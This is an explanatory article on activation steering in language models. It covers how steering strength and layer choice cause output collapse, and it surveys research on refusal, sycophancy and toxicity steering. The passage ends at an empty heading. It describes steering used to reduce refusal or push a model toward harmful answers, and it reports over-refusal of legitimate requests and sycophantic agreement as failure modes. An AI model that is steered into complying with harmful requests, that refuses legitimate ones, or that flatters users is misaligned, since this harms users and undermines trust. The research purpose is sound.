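# Output collapse in activation steering: how steering strength and layer choice affect safety and text quality

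## How activation steering works and what outputs it produces

Activation steering is a family of techniques for changing what a large language model writes without retraining it. While the model runs, an operator adds a fixed list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to the model's internal state. This shifts the text towards or away from some behaviour, making it more cheerful, for example, or less flattering. The technique needs little data, and safety researchers study it as a way to make models refuse harmful requests more reliably. Its characteristic failure is *output collapse*, in which too large a vector makes the model repeat itself, break off or write nonsense.

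### The residual stream and normalization

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers. GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model used in early steering experiments, has 1,600 numbers in each vector. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector at each token position, so the vector is the sum of the token's starting values and all the updates so far. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. Within a layer, a component called attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

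After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A 200-token reply takes 200 of these rounds, each of which depends on all the tokens chosen before it.

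The model rescales a copy of the residual stream to a standard size before attention, before the feed-forward network and again before the final scores. This is called *normalization*. GPT-2 subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, while Llama models divide by the root mean square. The next component therefore receives a vector of nearly constant length, though its direction varies. This matters for steering because adding a large vector to the residual stream makes normalization shrink everything else in the copy.

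### The steering vector

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, illustrate the usual recipe with the concept "code safety". The operator runs the model on a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious ones, and records the residual stream at a chosen layer each time. The average over the safe set is μ₊ and the average over the malicious set is μ₋. The steering vector is the difference between them:

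v = μ₊ − μ₋

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out, and what remains should be the direction that separates safe from malicious. When a new prompt comes in, the operator replaces the residual stream h at that layer with a shifted version:

h ← h + αv

The number α is the *steering strength*. Steering relies on the hypothesis that models represent high-level concepts as directions in the space of activations. This holds well enough for steering to work in many cases, but not all. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which many concepts could not be steered, and in which steering had the opposite of the intended effect on some prompts even for concepts that could.

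This simple form of the method dates from 2023, when Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. A year earlier, Subramani and colleagues had extracted steering vectors by running a separate optimization for each one. Activation addition needs no optimization. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues ran GPT-2-XL on a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, scaled the difference, and added it to the activations at the opening positions of a new prompt. When they added a vector made from the word "weddings" at the best layer, over 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

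In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used hundreds of pairs instead of one, which reduces the noise in the vector. (Later papers often cite this work as Rimsky.) Each pair was the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters at the end, one showing the behaviour and the other its opposite. They tested seven behaviours on Meta's Llama 2 Chat models, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

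The formula leaves a good deal open. Deshpande and colleagues count fourteen settings that someone has to fix before steering can start, from the choice of contrasting texts to the details of the edit. For the edit itself, the main ones are these:

- **Strength:** how large α should be.
- **Layers:** Turner and colleagues edit the residual stream at one layer, as do Panickssery and colleagues. Others edit every layer, which spares them the search for the best one.
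- **Token positions:** activation addition changes only the opening positions of the prompt. Contrastive activation addition changes every position after the prompt, so it acts on each new token as the model writes. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, also test variants that edit all tokens, prompt included.
- **Sign:** a positive α moves the model towards the behaviour in the first set of texts, a negative α away from it.

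The formula also doesn't depend on the residual stream's current value. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the edit adds the same amount whether or not the behaviour is already present in the context. Steering two prompts with the same α can therefore produce quite different final activations.

### Why strengths do not compare across papers

Turner and colleagues usually searched coefficients between 3 and 20. Panickssery and colleagues show sycophancy steering at 2 and −2. *AlphaSteer* (2025), a method for inducing refusal, raises its strength from 0 to 0.4. These values can't be compared directly as measures of steering strength, because the coefficient α multiplies a different quantity in each paper.

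Some researchers use the difference v unchanged, while others scale it to length one. Deshpande and colleagues test both versions. Panickssery and colleagues give the vectors for different behaviours the same length within each layer, but let that length vary between layers because the residual stream grows roughly exponentially through the model.

A better measure is *relative strength*, the length of what the operator adds divided by the length of the residual stream it is added to:

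relative strength = |α| × ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

The same reported strength, α = 2, can produce different relative strengths. If the residual stream has length 50 and the steering vector v has length 5, the operator adds a vector of length 10, and the relative strength is 10 / 50 = 0.2. If the operator first scales v to length one, the relative strength falls to 2 / 50 = 0.04. If the operator instead adds the unscaled vector at a later layer, where the residual stream has grown to length 200, the relative strength is 10 / 200 = 0.05.

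Turner and colleagues measured a vector built from "Anger" minus "Calm" and found that, at a coefficient of 10, the added vector was nearly ten times as long as the residual stream. They estimate that, after normalization, around 90% of the stream at the edited positions came from the steering vector and the rest from the prompt. A geometric calculation gives a similar result. If v is at right angles to h, a relative strength of 0.2 leaves the original content at about 98% of its former size after normalization, while a relative strength of 10 leaves it at about 10%.

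GPT-2-XL nevertheless wrote coherent, angry text under this edit, probably because the edit overwrote only a few positions at the start of the prompt. When Turner and colleagues changed the last position instead, the syntax reliably broke. Panickssery and colleagues edit every position after the prompt, and they note that this limits how strongly they can steer before the text degrades. Relative strengths are therefore comparable only between edits to the same kind of positions.

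The effect of steering also depends on the model. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) reports that Mistral 7B produced no usable text at α = −6 in any of five configurations. At the same setting, Llama 3.1 8B produced degenerate text in 25% to 57% of cases, depending on the configuration.

### Two uses for safety

In safety work, the operator can use the formula to add a direction that promotes refusal or subtract one tied to an unwanted trait.

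Panickssery and colleagues measured how adding or subtracting a refusal vector changes the answers of Llama 2 Chat models. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, the 13B model gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78 without steering, 0.86 with the vector added at a multiplier of 1, and 0.56 with it subtracted. Steering had almost no effect on the smaller 7B model's open-ended answers. GPT-4 rated how much refusal they contained at 4.60, 4.62 and 4.62 for multipliers of −1, 0 and 1. An operator who sees so little effect may be tempted to increase the steering strength.

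A variant of this method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) identifies features that mediate refusal in Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini model and shows that holding them at a high value made the model refuse unsafe prompts more often. Such directions may not be general. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that a single direction is enough to control the refusals that safety training produces in two small models, but not refusal in general contexts.

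Panickssery and colleagues told Llama 2 7B that people should eat only dessert for all meals, and asked what it thought. When they added the sycophancy vector, the model called this a great idea; when they subtracted it, the model politely disagreed and explained that desserts are high in sugar and fat. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) reports a larger test of subtraction (negative α) on NSFW ("not safe for work") content, which a scorer graded from 0 to 2. Of 32,275 outputs that had scored 1 without steering, 26,754 dropped to 0 with it, but 2,060 of the 17,170 outputs that had been clean no longer were.

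Adding a steering vector and subtracting one are mathematically the same operation, since subtracting a "malicious minus safe" vector is the same as adding a "safe minus malicious" one. The two uses differ in the texts used to compute the vector. A refusal vector is computed from examples of refusing, so adding it steers the model towards a particular kind of reply. Subtracting a vector for an unwanted trait only steers the model away from that trait. The rest of the model determines whether the output is a refusal, a decent answer or unreadable text.

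### What the steered model can write

Suppose one user asks how to get into a neighbour's house while the family is away, and another, who has lost a key, asks how to get back into their own. The table lists the replies needed to understand the rest of the subject.

| Output | Request | What the reply looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Neighbour's house | A readable answer that explains how to break in |
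| Refusal | Neighbour's house | A readable statement that the model will not help |
| Safe redirection | Neighbour's house | A readable answer to a safer question, such as how to contact the neighbour |
| Collapse | Neighbour's house | "I cannot the the house the the", or two words and then nothing |
| Over-refusal | Own house | A readable refusal of a request that called for help |

Real replies often mix these. When asked for help hacking into a friend's Instagram account, Llama 2 7B Chat refused, explained that this was illegal, and then redirected the user by suggesting asking the friend directly. Panickssery and colleagues compared the model's activations during this reply with their refusal vector. The activations pointed along the vector at the words "I cannot help" and against it at the words describing the hack.

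Unlike everything else in the table, collapsed output is not an answer. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls such text *degenerate* and defines it as output with recognizable word-like units but no coherent meaning: repeated words or phrases, runs of punctuation, fragments such as "…", or formatting that continues without content. A collapsed reply to the first user contains no burglary advice, so an automated safety check can wrongly count it as a success. The second user may get the same nonsense under the same steering.

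### Over-suppression

*Over-suppression* means steering a model away from unsafe behaviour so strongly that it also stops giving legitimate answers. In mild cases the model refuses or evades harmless requests but still writes well, and in extreme cases its output collapses.

The word is not an established term in steering research, and researchers describe the same problem in other ways. *BarrierSteer* (2026) notes that a stronger correction generally makes a model more robust to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) but can increase "over-refusal" or make the model less useful. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, describes a model that becomes "overly conservative" as a fixed strength rises from 0.25 to 0.75. "Suppression" by itself also has more than one meaning. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized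 on a single example generalize?* uses it for the goal of making a given piece of text less likely, while *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) uses it for scaling down the individual activation units that matter least for a task.

*Prototype Language Models* tests steering with α at 0, −1, −2, −5 and −20. The NSFW score falls at every step, while text quality stays flat through −5. At −20 the NSFW score is close to zero, but text quality has dropped sharply. Steering can also cause milder losses while the text still reads well. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that steering a model to refuse more often lowers its scores on several benchmarks, even on safe inputs.

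The effect of steering depends on more than the size of the edit. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), suppressing several features at once made a model fill its answer with placeholder text in 4 of 12 replies to a request for a recipe. Random edits that displaced the residual stream by a matching amount did so in 2 of 400. Twelve replies is a small sample, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance, and it suggests that what an edit removes can matter as much as how far it moves the residual stream.

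## Why too much steering strength breaks the output

A steering vector changes the score of every token in the vocabulary, including tokens unrelated to the behaviour the operator wants. When the steering strength α is low, these changes are small compared with the scores from the prompt. As α grows, the changes outweigh those scores, until the prompt no longer affects the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed this process mathematically, first in a simplified model that they could solve exactly and then for a real transformer at very large α.

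### A simplified model of steering

The simplified model has no attention, feed-forward networks or normalization. It stores one vector h for each context (the text so far) and multiplies h by a matrix W to get a score for each token. Taimeskhanov and colleagues add three assumptions:

- Every token belongs to exactly one concept, and a context contains tokens from only one concept.
- A token has one probability after contexts of its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts.
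- The model has learned these probabilities perfectly.

As they acknowledge, real text mixes concepts, and an abstract behaviour such as refusal has no vocabulary of its own. In return, the assumptions give an exact formula. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after the contexts that show the target concept, minus its average log-probability after the contrasting ones. If p(z) is the token's probability without steering, its probability at strength α is:

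p(z) × exp(α M(z)) / Σ p(z′) × exp(α M(z′))

Each unit of α therefore multiplies the token's weight by exp(M(z)), and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. M is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others.

An invented example with four tokens shows what this does. Suppose "Sorry" and "No" are the refusal tokens, and "Sure" and "First" are the compliance tokens. After a compliant context the model gives them probabilities of 2%, 18%, 50% and 30%. After a refusing context it gives them 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%. Steering the compliant context towards refusal produces these probabilities:

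| Token | Multiplier per unit of α | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 20 | 2% | 12% | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| "No" | 2.2 | 18% | 36% | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| "Sure" | 0.2 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| "First" | 0.33 | 30% | 23% | 10% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| Both refusal tokens | – | 20% | 47% | 80% | 99% | over 99.9% |

At α = 1, the steering vector moves the compliant context exactly onto the refusing one, so the model gives the probabilities it learned for refusals. Above α = 1, steering applies the same multipliers to those probabilities again, and the model outputs distributions it was never trained to produce.

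Although "No" is a refusal token, its probability rises and then falls as α increases. The slope of the curve equals the token's current probability times the difference between its M(z) and the average M across all tokens. Steering moves probability towards tokens with a high M, so this average rises with α. A token's probability therefore starts to fall once the average passes its M. Only the tokens with the highest M keep rising, and those with the lowest M fall throughout.

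Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of every off-target token peaks at a lower steering strength α than that of every target token. Between these peaks there can be a range where the model favours the target concept but several next words are still likely, and they propose a two-step search for α around this range. The peaks shift with the prompt, so a strength that suits one request may be too high for another.

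The combined probability of the target tokens, F, follows an S-shaped curve as α increases. Its slope is F × (1 − F) times the average M of the target tokens minus the average M of the rest. The curve is therefore flat near 0 and 1, steep in between, and never decreases. In the example, refusal looks most successful at α = 3, where the model gives almost all the probability to "Sorry".

According to the paper's prose, the probability of an off-target concept "converges back to its unsteered value", but this contradicts the paper's theorem, in which the change in probability tends to minus the unsteered value, so the probability goes to zero. The proof supports the theorem. At either extreme of α, all the probability moves to the tokens with the highest or the lowest M, so a concept that contains neither loses all its probability, and raising the strength further will not restore it.

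Taimeskhanov and colleagues also calculate the cost to the model as a whole. They measure it by *cross-entropy*, the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next in a body of text. For small α the increase is:

½ × V × α²

Here V is the variance of M(z) over the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over contexts. Doubling a small α therefore quadruples the increase in loss. There is no linear term in α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of the loss. They conclude from this that steering necessarily degrades global performance. But the result applies to text like the training data. On other text, such as refusals of harmful requests, a small amount of steering could lower the loss.

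### The limit in a real transformer

A real transformer has normalization, which changes what happens at large α. If the operator adds αv at some layer, the residual stream after the last layer is:

h + αv + R(α)

R(α) is the sum of all the updates from the later layers. Because those layers read normalized copies of the stream, their updates stay within a fixed bound, while αv grows without limit. When the model normalizes the stream before computing the final scores, the parts that don't grow shrink towards nothing:

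LN(h + αv + R(α)) → LN(v) as α → +∞, and → LN(−v) as α → −∞

LN stands for normalization. The model multiplies the result by its output matrix W, so the token scores approach LN(±v)Wᵀ. The prompt can affect the scores only through h and R(α), which have both dropped out, so the model gives the same probabilities after every prompt. If the operator also steers each new position, the model gives the same probabilities at every step of the reply, and software that always picks the most likely token will repeat that token.

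In a real transformer, several tokens can keep some probability even when α is large, because normalization stops the scores from growing and leaves a fixed distribution. In the simplified model, the scores keep growing with α, so the leading token ends up with all the probability. The cross-entropy of the real transformer also levels off, because the input eventually stops affecting the output, and a larger α cannot reduce its effect any further.

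The limit for negative α matters to operators who subtract a vector for an unwanted trait. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered models to α = −200, none of the leading tokens they plotted was related to the concept. Subtracting a toxicity vector too strongly could produce text that contains no toxic words but also doesn't answer the question.

The proof requires the vector to be present at every position, so it doesn't cover edits to only the start of the prompt, such as those of Turner and colleagues.

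### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They built steering vectors for twelve concepts, including evil, joy, sycophancy and medicine, using 500 generated texts on each side of the contrast.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues plotted the eight tokens that ranked highest at α = 200. Most of these rose and then fell as α increased, and a few kept rising, as predicted. The high-ranking tokens were usually related to the concept, such as "horrifying" and "murderous" for evil, or "cardiovascular" and "clinical" for medicine. This relationship was weaker when they steered early layers. The values of M at the final layer identified the tokens that would dominate, but those at intermediate layers generally did not. The simplified model therefore predicts the shape of the curves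 better than it predicts which tokens will dominate. The plots include only tokens that ended up near the top, so they provide little information about the rest of the vocabulary.

To estimate how often a concept appeared in the output, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and used another model, Gemma 3 12B, to judge them. The S-shaped curve appeared in most cases, and it was cleaner for joy than for harder concepts such as lying. The researchers instructed the judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense, so collapsed output could still score high.

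Some curves departed from the S shape because, in certain layers and over a range of strengths, a hyphen or a full stop became the most likely token, and the output degenerated without containing words from the concept. Scoring errors caused other departures. When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, which produced an early rise followed by a dip. More precise instructions for the judge removed most of the early rise.

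The prediction for cross-entropy held most consistently. In all the models, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose as α moved away from 0 in either direction, then levelled off at large strengths. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell as the strength of the "evil" vector increased.

### Where collapse begins

The limit describes infinitely strong steering, but models collapse at moderate strengths. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this happens because training concentrates a model's activations in a small region of activation space, and the later layers can only interpret vectors in or near that region. Steering moves an activation along a straight line, which eventually leaves the region.

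To test this, they took pairs of answers on opposite sides of a concept, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. *Preference* is the log-odds of one answer over the other. *Utility* is the log-odds that the model gives either of the two answers rather than anything else, including nonsense. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, preference rose linearly with steering strength, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as steering got stronger in either direction. Methods that edit the model's weights produced similar curves, so the trade-off isn't limited to adding a vector.

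The preference curve could arise without a special region of activations. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the log-odds between two tokens also change linearly with α, at a rate of M(z) − M(z′), and in a real transformer normalization would flatten that line. The region remains a hypothesis. Xu and colleagues assume that it exists and show that curves based on it fit their measurements closely, but the fit doesn't establish where the region is or when an activation leaves it.

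Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, measured the point of collapse in terms of relative strength. He studied single neurons in the feed-forward network. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector v to the residual stream, and this vector is usually almost at right angles to the stream. If g is the relative strength, the original stream and the added vector form the two short sides of a right triangle with lengths 1 and g. The steered stream is the long side, with length √(1 + g²). Its alignment with the added vector is:

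cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

The alignment is 0 without steering, 0.71 when the added vector is as long as the stream, and close to 1 when the vector is much longer than the stream. Measurements on six models agreed with the formula to within about 0.02.

In this framework steering works only if the behaviour changes at a lower alignment than the one at which the text collapses. Liu calls the interval between the two a *control window*, which corresponds to the usable range of strengths. For refusal he puts the trigger near cos θ = 0.45, where the effect reaches about half its full size. Solving the formula for g gives:

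g = 0.45 / √(1 − 0.45²) ≈ 0.5

The added vector must therefore be about half as long as the residual stream. Liu then added the vectors of 24 randomly chosen neurons per model at increasing strengths and counted the output as collapsed when fewer than 30% of its word pairs were distinct. The table shows the average relative strength at collapse for six of his eight models. The last column, calculated from g, shows how much of the original stream's size remains after normalization.

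| Model | g at collapse | cos θ at collapse | Original content remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 1.37 | 0.81 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 | 0.83 | 57% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.65 | 0.86 | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.79 | 0.87 | 49% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 1.38 | 0.81 | 59% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 96% |

In the five Qwen and Llama models that Liu tested, the output collapsed at a steering strength g between 1.37 and 1.65, roughly three times the strength needed to change refusal. Gemma's output collapsed at 0.31, well below the 0.5 needed to change refusal, so any strength high enough to change refusal in Gemma also breaks its output.

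Gemma's output collapsed even though 96% of the original content's size remained, so collapse can happen without the steering vector overpowering the whole stream. Liu attributes the difference to how unevenly length is spread across the entries of Gemma's residual stream, as measured by the *participation ratio*, which indicates how many entries carry most of a vector's length. The median was 1.1 in Gemma, compared with 7.7 to 27.5 in the Qwen and Llama models. Almost all the length of Gemma's stream is in a single entry, and the information the model needs for writing has to fit in the rest.

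A rough calculation supports this explanation. On the usual definition, a participation ratio of 1.1 means that one dominant entry holds about 95% of the squared length, so the other entries combined are 22% as long as the whole stream. A vector with a relative strength of 0.31 that avoids the dominant entry is about 1.4 times as long as the other entries combined, which is close to the ratio at which the Qwen and Llama models collapse. But the evidence across models is thin, because Liu's correlation of 0.67 between participation ratio and collapse strength isn't statistically significant with eight models, and Gemma is the only fragile one among them.

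Individual neurons also vary widely around these averages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation was 29% of the mean. For one refusal-related neuron in that model, the trigger was at cos θ = 0.47 and collapse was at 0.68 (g ≈ 0.53 and 0.93), so the output collapsed at less than twice the strength needed to trigger the behavior. Counting distinct word pairs also detects repetition better than fluent nonsense, so the text may have stopped making sense at lower strengths than the table suggests.

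### From single neurons to difference-of-means vectors

Safety work mostly uses difference-of-means vectors, and Liu leaves direct tests of steering vectors to future work. The geometry does carry over, with one correction. A difference-of-means vector need not be at right angles to the residual stream, since a prompt that already shows some of the behaviour may produce a stream that points partly along it. If c is the alignment before steering, the alignment afterwards is:

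cos θ = (c + g) / √(1 + 2cg + g²)

At a relative strength of g = 0.5, a prompt with a starting alignment of c = 0.3 reaches an alignment of 0.64, while one that starts at c = −0.3 reaches only 0.21. The same relative strength can therefore push one prompt past a trigger of 0.45 and leave another below it.

Liu's thresholds may not apply to other interventions. He measured the refusal trigger with edits that reduce refusal, and increasing refusal may require a different strength. His collapse figures come from randomly chosen neurons, whereas a difference-of-means vector points along a direction that the model uses to distinguish two kinds of text. Later layers may respond more strongly to such a direction, so both the intended effect and the collapse could occur at a lower g.

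Some researchers already set the strength of difference-of-means vectors in relative terms. For example, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) varies it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. But edits of equal relative size can still have unequal effects. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested directions from sparse autoencoders, with strengths scaled to the norm of the residual stream. The range of strengths that worked at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model made the text collapse at layer 24. The paper attributes this to the norm being about 2.5 times as large at layer 24, but the scaling kept the relative strength equal, so something other than relative strength must differ between the two layers.

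Difference-of-means vectors do cause collapse in larger models. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), adding them to layers 0 to 15 of Qwen3.5 27B at strengths of 3 and 5 produced repeated markers and near-empty text. Because these strengths multiply vectors at sixteen layers at once, they can't be read as values of g. According to the paper, its results don't establish a universal best strength or a sudden transition.

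### Directions to which the model is unusually sensitive

Relative strength is measured the same way in every direction, but a model can be far more sensitive to changes along some directions than others. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) measures this sensitivity with the *steering Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of a loss with respect to the entries of the steering vector. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability of a token that begins the desired behaviour, such as the "I" of "I can't help with that". The loss curves strongly along *sharp* directions, where a small change to the vector has a large effect on it, and only slightly along *flat* directions, where the same change has little effect.

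The main part of the matrix is:

α² × average of JᵀSJ

J describes how the token scores respond to small changes in the activation, and S is the covariance matrix of the model's next-token choice. Sharp directions are therefore mostly those that the later layers amplify into large changes in the scores. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the curvature of this term along the steering vector is α² times the variance of M(z), the same quantity that determines how much steering raises the cross-entropy at low strength.

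Azizi and colleagues estimated the matrix for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using four behaviours and three layers per model. In these 36 cases, the largest estimated curvature was 50 to 3,727 times the smallest. They defined the sharp part of a steering vector as its component along the 15 sharpest of roughly 4,000 directions. This part made up only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length.

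A small part of the steering vector can account for most of the effect, because each direction's contribution depends on its curvature multiplied by the vector's squared length along it. In one of the Llama 3.1 8B vectors, the part in high-curvature directions holds 2.6% of the squared length. If the curvature there were 100 times that of the rest, this part would contribute 2.6 units against 0.97, or 73% of the total.

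Measurements during generation support the same conclusion. Azizi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B with and without steering at α = 3. Removing the sharp part of the vector made the difference three to four times smaller. They conclude that the sharp part accounts for essentially all of the difference, but a quarter to a third of it remained. In the refusal tests at α = 5, steering with the sharp part alone produced incoherent output in 70% to 100% of cases.

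Removing the sharp part also improved the intended behaviour in all 25 conditions tested. Ordinary contrastive steering towards refusal had lowered the refusal rate of Qwen2.5 7B from 78% to between 36% and 44%, and the cleaned vector raised it to between 88% and 98%. Each condition had only 50 completions, and refusal scoring was imperfect. On unsteered Mistral 7B, keyword matching found refusals in 12% of replies, while a language model judge found them in 52%.

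Azizi and colleagues present stronger evidence that steering along sharp directions disrupts the output than that it reverses the intended behaviour, as the paper's title claims. They report that steering along these directions made the wrong token more likely than the right one on 53% to 100% of inputs. Random directions did the same on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions, so much of the apparent reversal isn't specific to sharp directions.

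The curvature calculation covers only the first token of the reply, at α = 1, so it can't be used to predict the strength at which a longer text will collapse. But it may explain why two vectors of the same relative strength can behave so differently. If a difference-of-means vector has a larger sharp part than the randomly chosen neurons in Liu's tests, it may break the text well below g = 1.4.

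## What collapse looks like as the model writes

Each token of a reply depends on the ones before it, so steering can damage the text gradually or trigger a failure partway through from which the model doesn't recover. *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines these failures in open-ended replies by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It covers seven behaviours relevant to alignment and uses the method of Panickssery and colleagues, which adds the steering vector at every position after the prompt.

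The paper sorts the failures into *repetition collapse* and *truncation collapse*, with a numerical criterion for each. Under some conditions collapse sets in abruptly. How easily it happens depends on the behaviour and on whether the operator adds or subtracts the vector, as well as on steering strength. Steering only the early tokens of the reply reduced collapse and kept the intended effect.

### Forms of collapse

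In repetition collapse, the model produces the same word or phrase over and over. In truncation collapse, the reply breaks off partway. *Agent MechSuits* (2026), which steers AI agents working in a command line, gives a judge model written rules for identifying both. A repetition loop is the same sentence or phrase three or more times, with at most minor changes of wording. A truncation is an output that ends mid-sentence, with no complete sentence in any later step. Clear refusals and short outputs that end in a complete sentence don't count as collapse, and neither does incoherent text that neither loops nor breaks off.

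Steering can truncate a reply by making the end-of-text token more likely. The model chooses among all tokens at each step and ends the reply when it selects this one, and steering changes its score along with the rest. If the end-of-text token has a constant probability of 0.5% per step, the average reply is 200 tokens long. If steering raises that probability to 10%, the average falls to 10 tokens.

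Steering can also prevent a reply from ending. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) studies models stored at reduced numerical precision and counts a *termination failure* when a reply reaches 2,048 tokens without an end token or repeats itself heavily. It warns that steering towards longer reasoning can make such failures more common. It excludes failed replies when measuring reasoning length, because a loop that runs to the limit would otherwise look like thorough reasoning.

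Some collapsed text is incoherent without repeating or stopping early. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) compares the output of several small models by *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a language model would be choosing among at each step. A Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters produced repetitive strings such as "contentment contentment", which are so predictable that their perplexity stayed low. Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 instead produced incoherent text, with perplexities of 1,870 and over 2,400, and Qwen2.5 switched into Chinese characters.

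The fixed distribution that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived for very strong steering can produce a loop if one token holds most of the probability, or a jumble if many unrelated tokens share it. *Greedy decoding*, which always picks the most likely token, would produce a loop in either case. Both patterns also occur outside steering. *KV-Rescue* (2026) describes them in reasoning models that have lost part of their stored context to a memory-saving technique. These models produce jumbles of unrelated punctuation, symbols and mixed scripts, or loops that run until the length limit.

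### From wrong facts to repeated words

Steered text can become inaccurate well before its grammar breaks down. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models while they summarized conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They built difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, and tested steering strengths from −5 to 5, mostly on random samples of 250 articles.

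Quality fell substantially in all the models beyond a steering strength of 2 in either direction. The summaries first included invented facts that suited the steering, more so with sentiment than with readability. At higher strengths, the models repeated words closely associated with the steering direction. Larger models still wrote coherent and faithful summaries at strengths that badly degraded those of smaller models.

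The first stage matters for safety work because a test for repetition would miss it. The second stage resembles the limit for very strong steering, where tokens related to the concept usually get most of the probability. The second stage can also distort the scores used to measure success. In Llama 8B, topic scores rose up to a strength of 2, then fell at 5 as the text broke down, but sentiment scores kept rising to the end of the range of strengths.

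Toxicity steering caused the steepest decline. It degraded Llama 8B's summaries at strengths above 1, whereas under sentiment steering their similarity to reference summaries stayed stable up to 1.5. The model wrote almost nothing toxic until the strength reached about 2, and by then the output was often a loop of toxic keywords. Braun and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses toxic text until the vector pushes the activations outside their normal range.

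A simpler possible explanation is that the vectors differ in length. Braun and colleagues multiply each raw difference vector by the strength without first scaling the vectors to a common length, so a strength of 2 may add a longer vector for toxicity than for sentiment. But length can't explain why, in the workshop paper, steering in one direction along a vector caused more collapse than steering in the other. Adding and subtracting the same vector at the same strength moves the residual stream equally far, so the cause has to lie in how the model processes the two resulting activations.

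### Coherence at five strengths

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* shows how quickly a larger model can lose coherence. Its steering vectors come from the difference between Qwen3.5 27B and a copy trained to write insecure code, and they push the model towards harmful answers. To test steering strength, the researchers added the vectors at layers 0 to 15 and gave the model 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test set. One judge scored whether each reply was harmful, and another scored its coherence from 0 to 100, where a score above 50 counted as coherent.

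| Strength | Coherent replies (of 313) | Mean coherence | Replies both coherent and harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 94.05 | 1 |
| 2 | at least 27 | – | 27 |
| 2.5 | at least 117 | – | 117 |
| 3 | 63 | 26.43 | 40 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.30 | 0 |

The lower bounds follow from the last column, which counts only replies that passed the coherence check. Harmful replies fell from 117 to none because the model had mostly stopped answering. Without the coherence scores, this drop could be mistaken for a return to safe behaviour. Of the 63 replies that were still coherent at a strength of 3, 40 were harmful, so the model was no safer when it wrote coherently.

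The paper prints the start of two outputs for the same request. At a steering strength of 3, the output starts with the same markup tag four times in a row. At 5, it starts with a line-break tag and two end-of-text markers. The first looks like repetition collapse and the second like truncation collapse, but one request isn't enough to show that truncation usually follows repetition as strength increases.

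Between strengths of 1 and 3, the share of coherent replies fell from 100% to 20%. A decline can be this steep partly because the risk of collapse compounds over the length of a reply. Suppose every token carries the same small chance of starting a failure from which the model never recovers. Raising that chance from 0.1% to 1% raises the share of 200-token replies that collapse from 18% to 87%. A modest increase in strength could therefore take a model from occasional to near-certain collapse, even if its effect on each token grew smoothly. Longer replies would collapse at lower strengths, so thresholds measured on short completions may be too high for longer ones.

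### How a small push builds up

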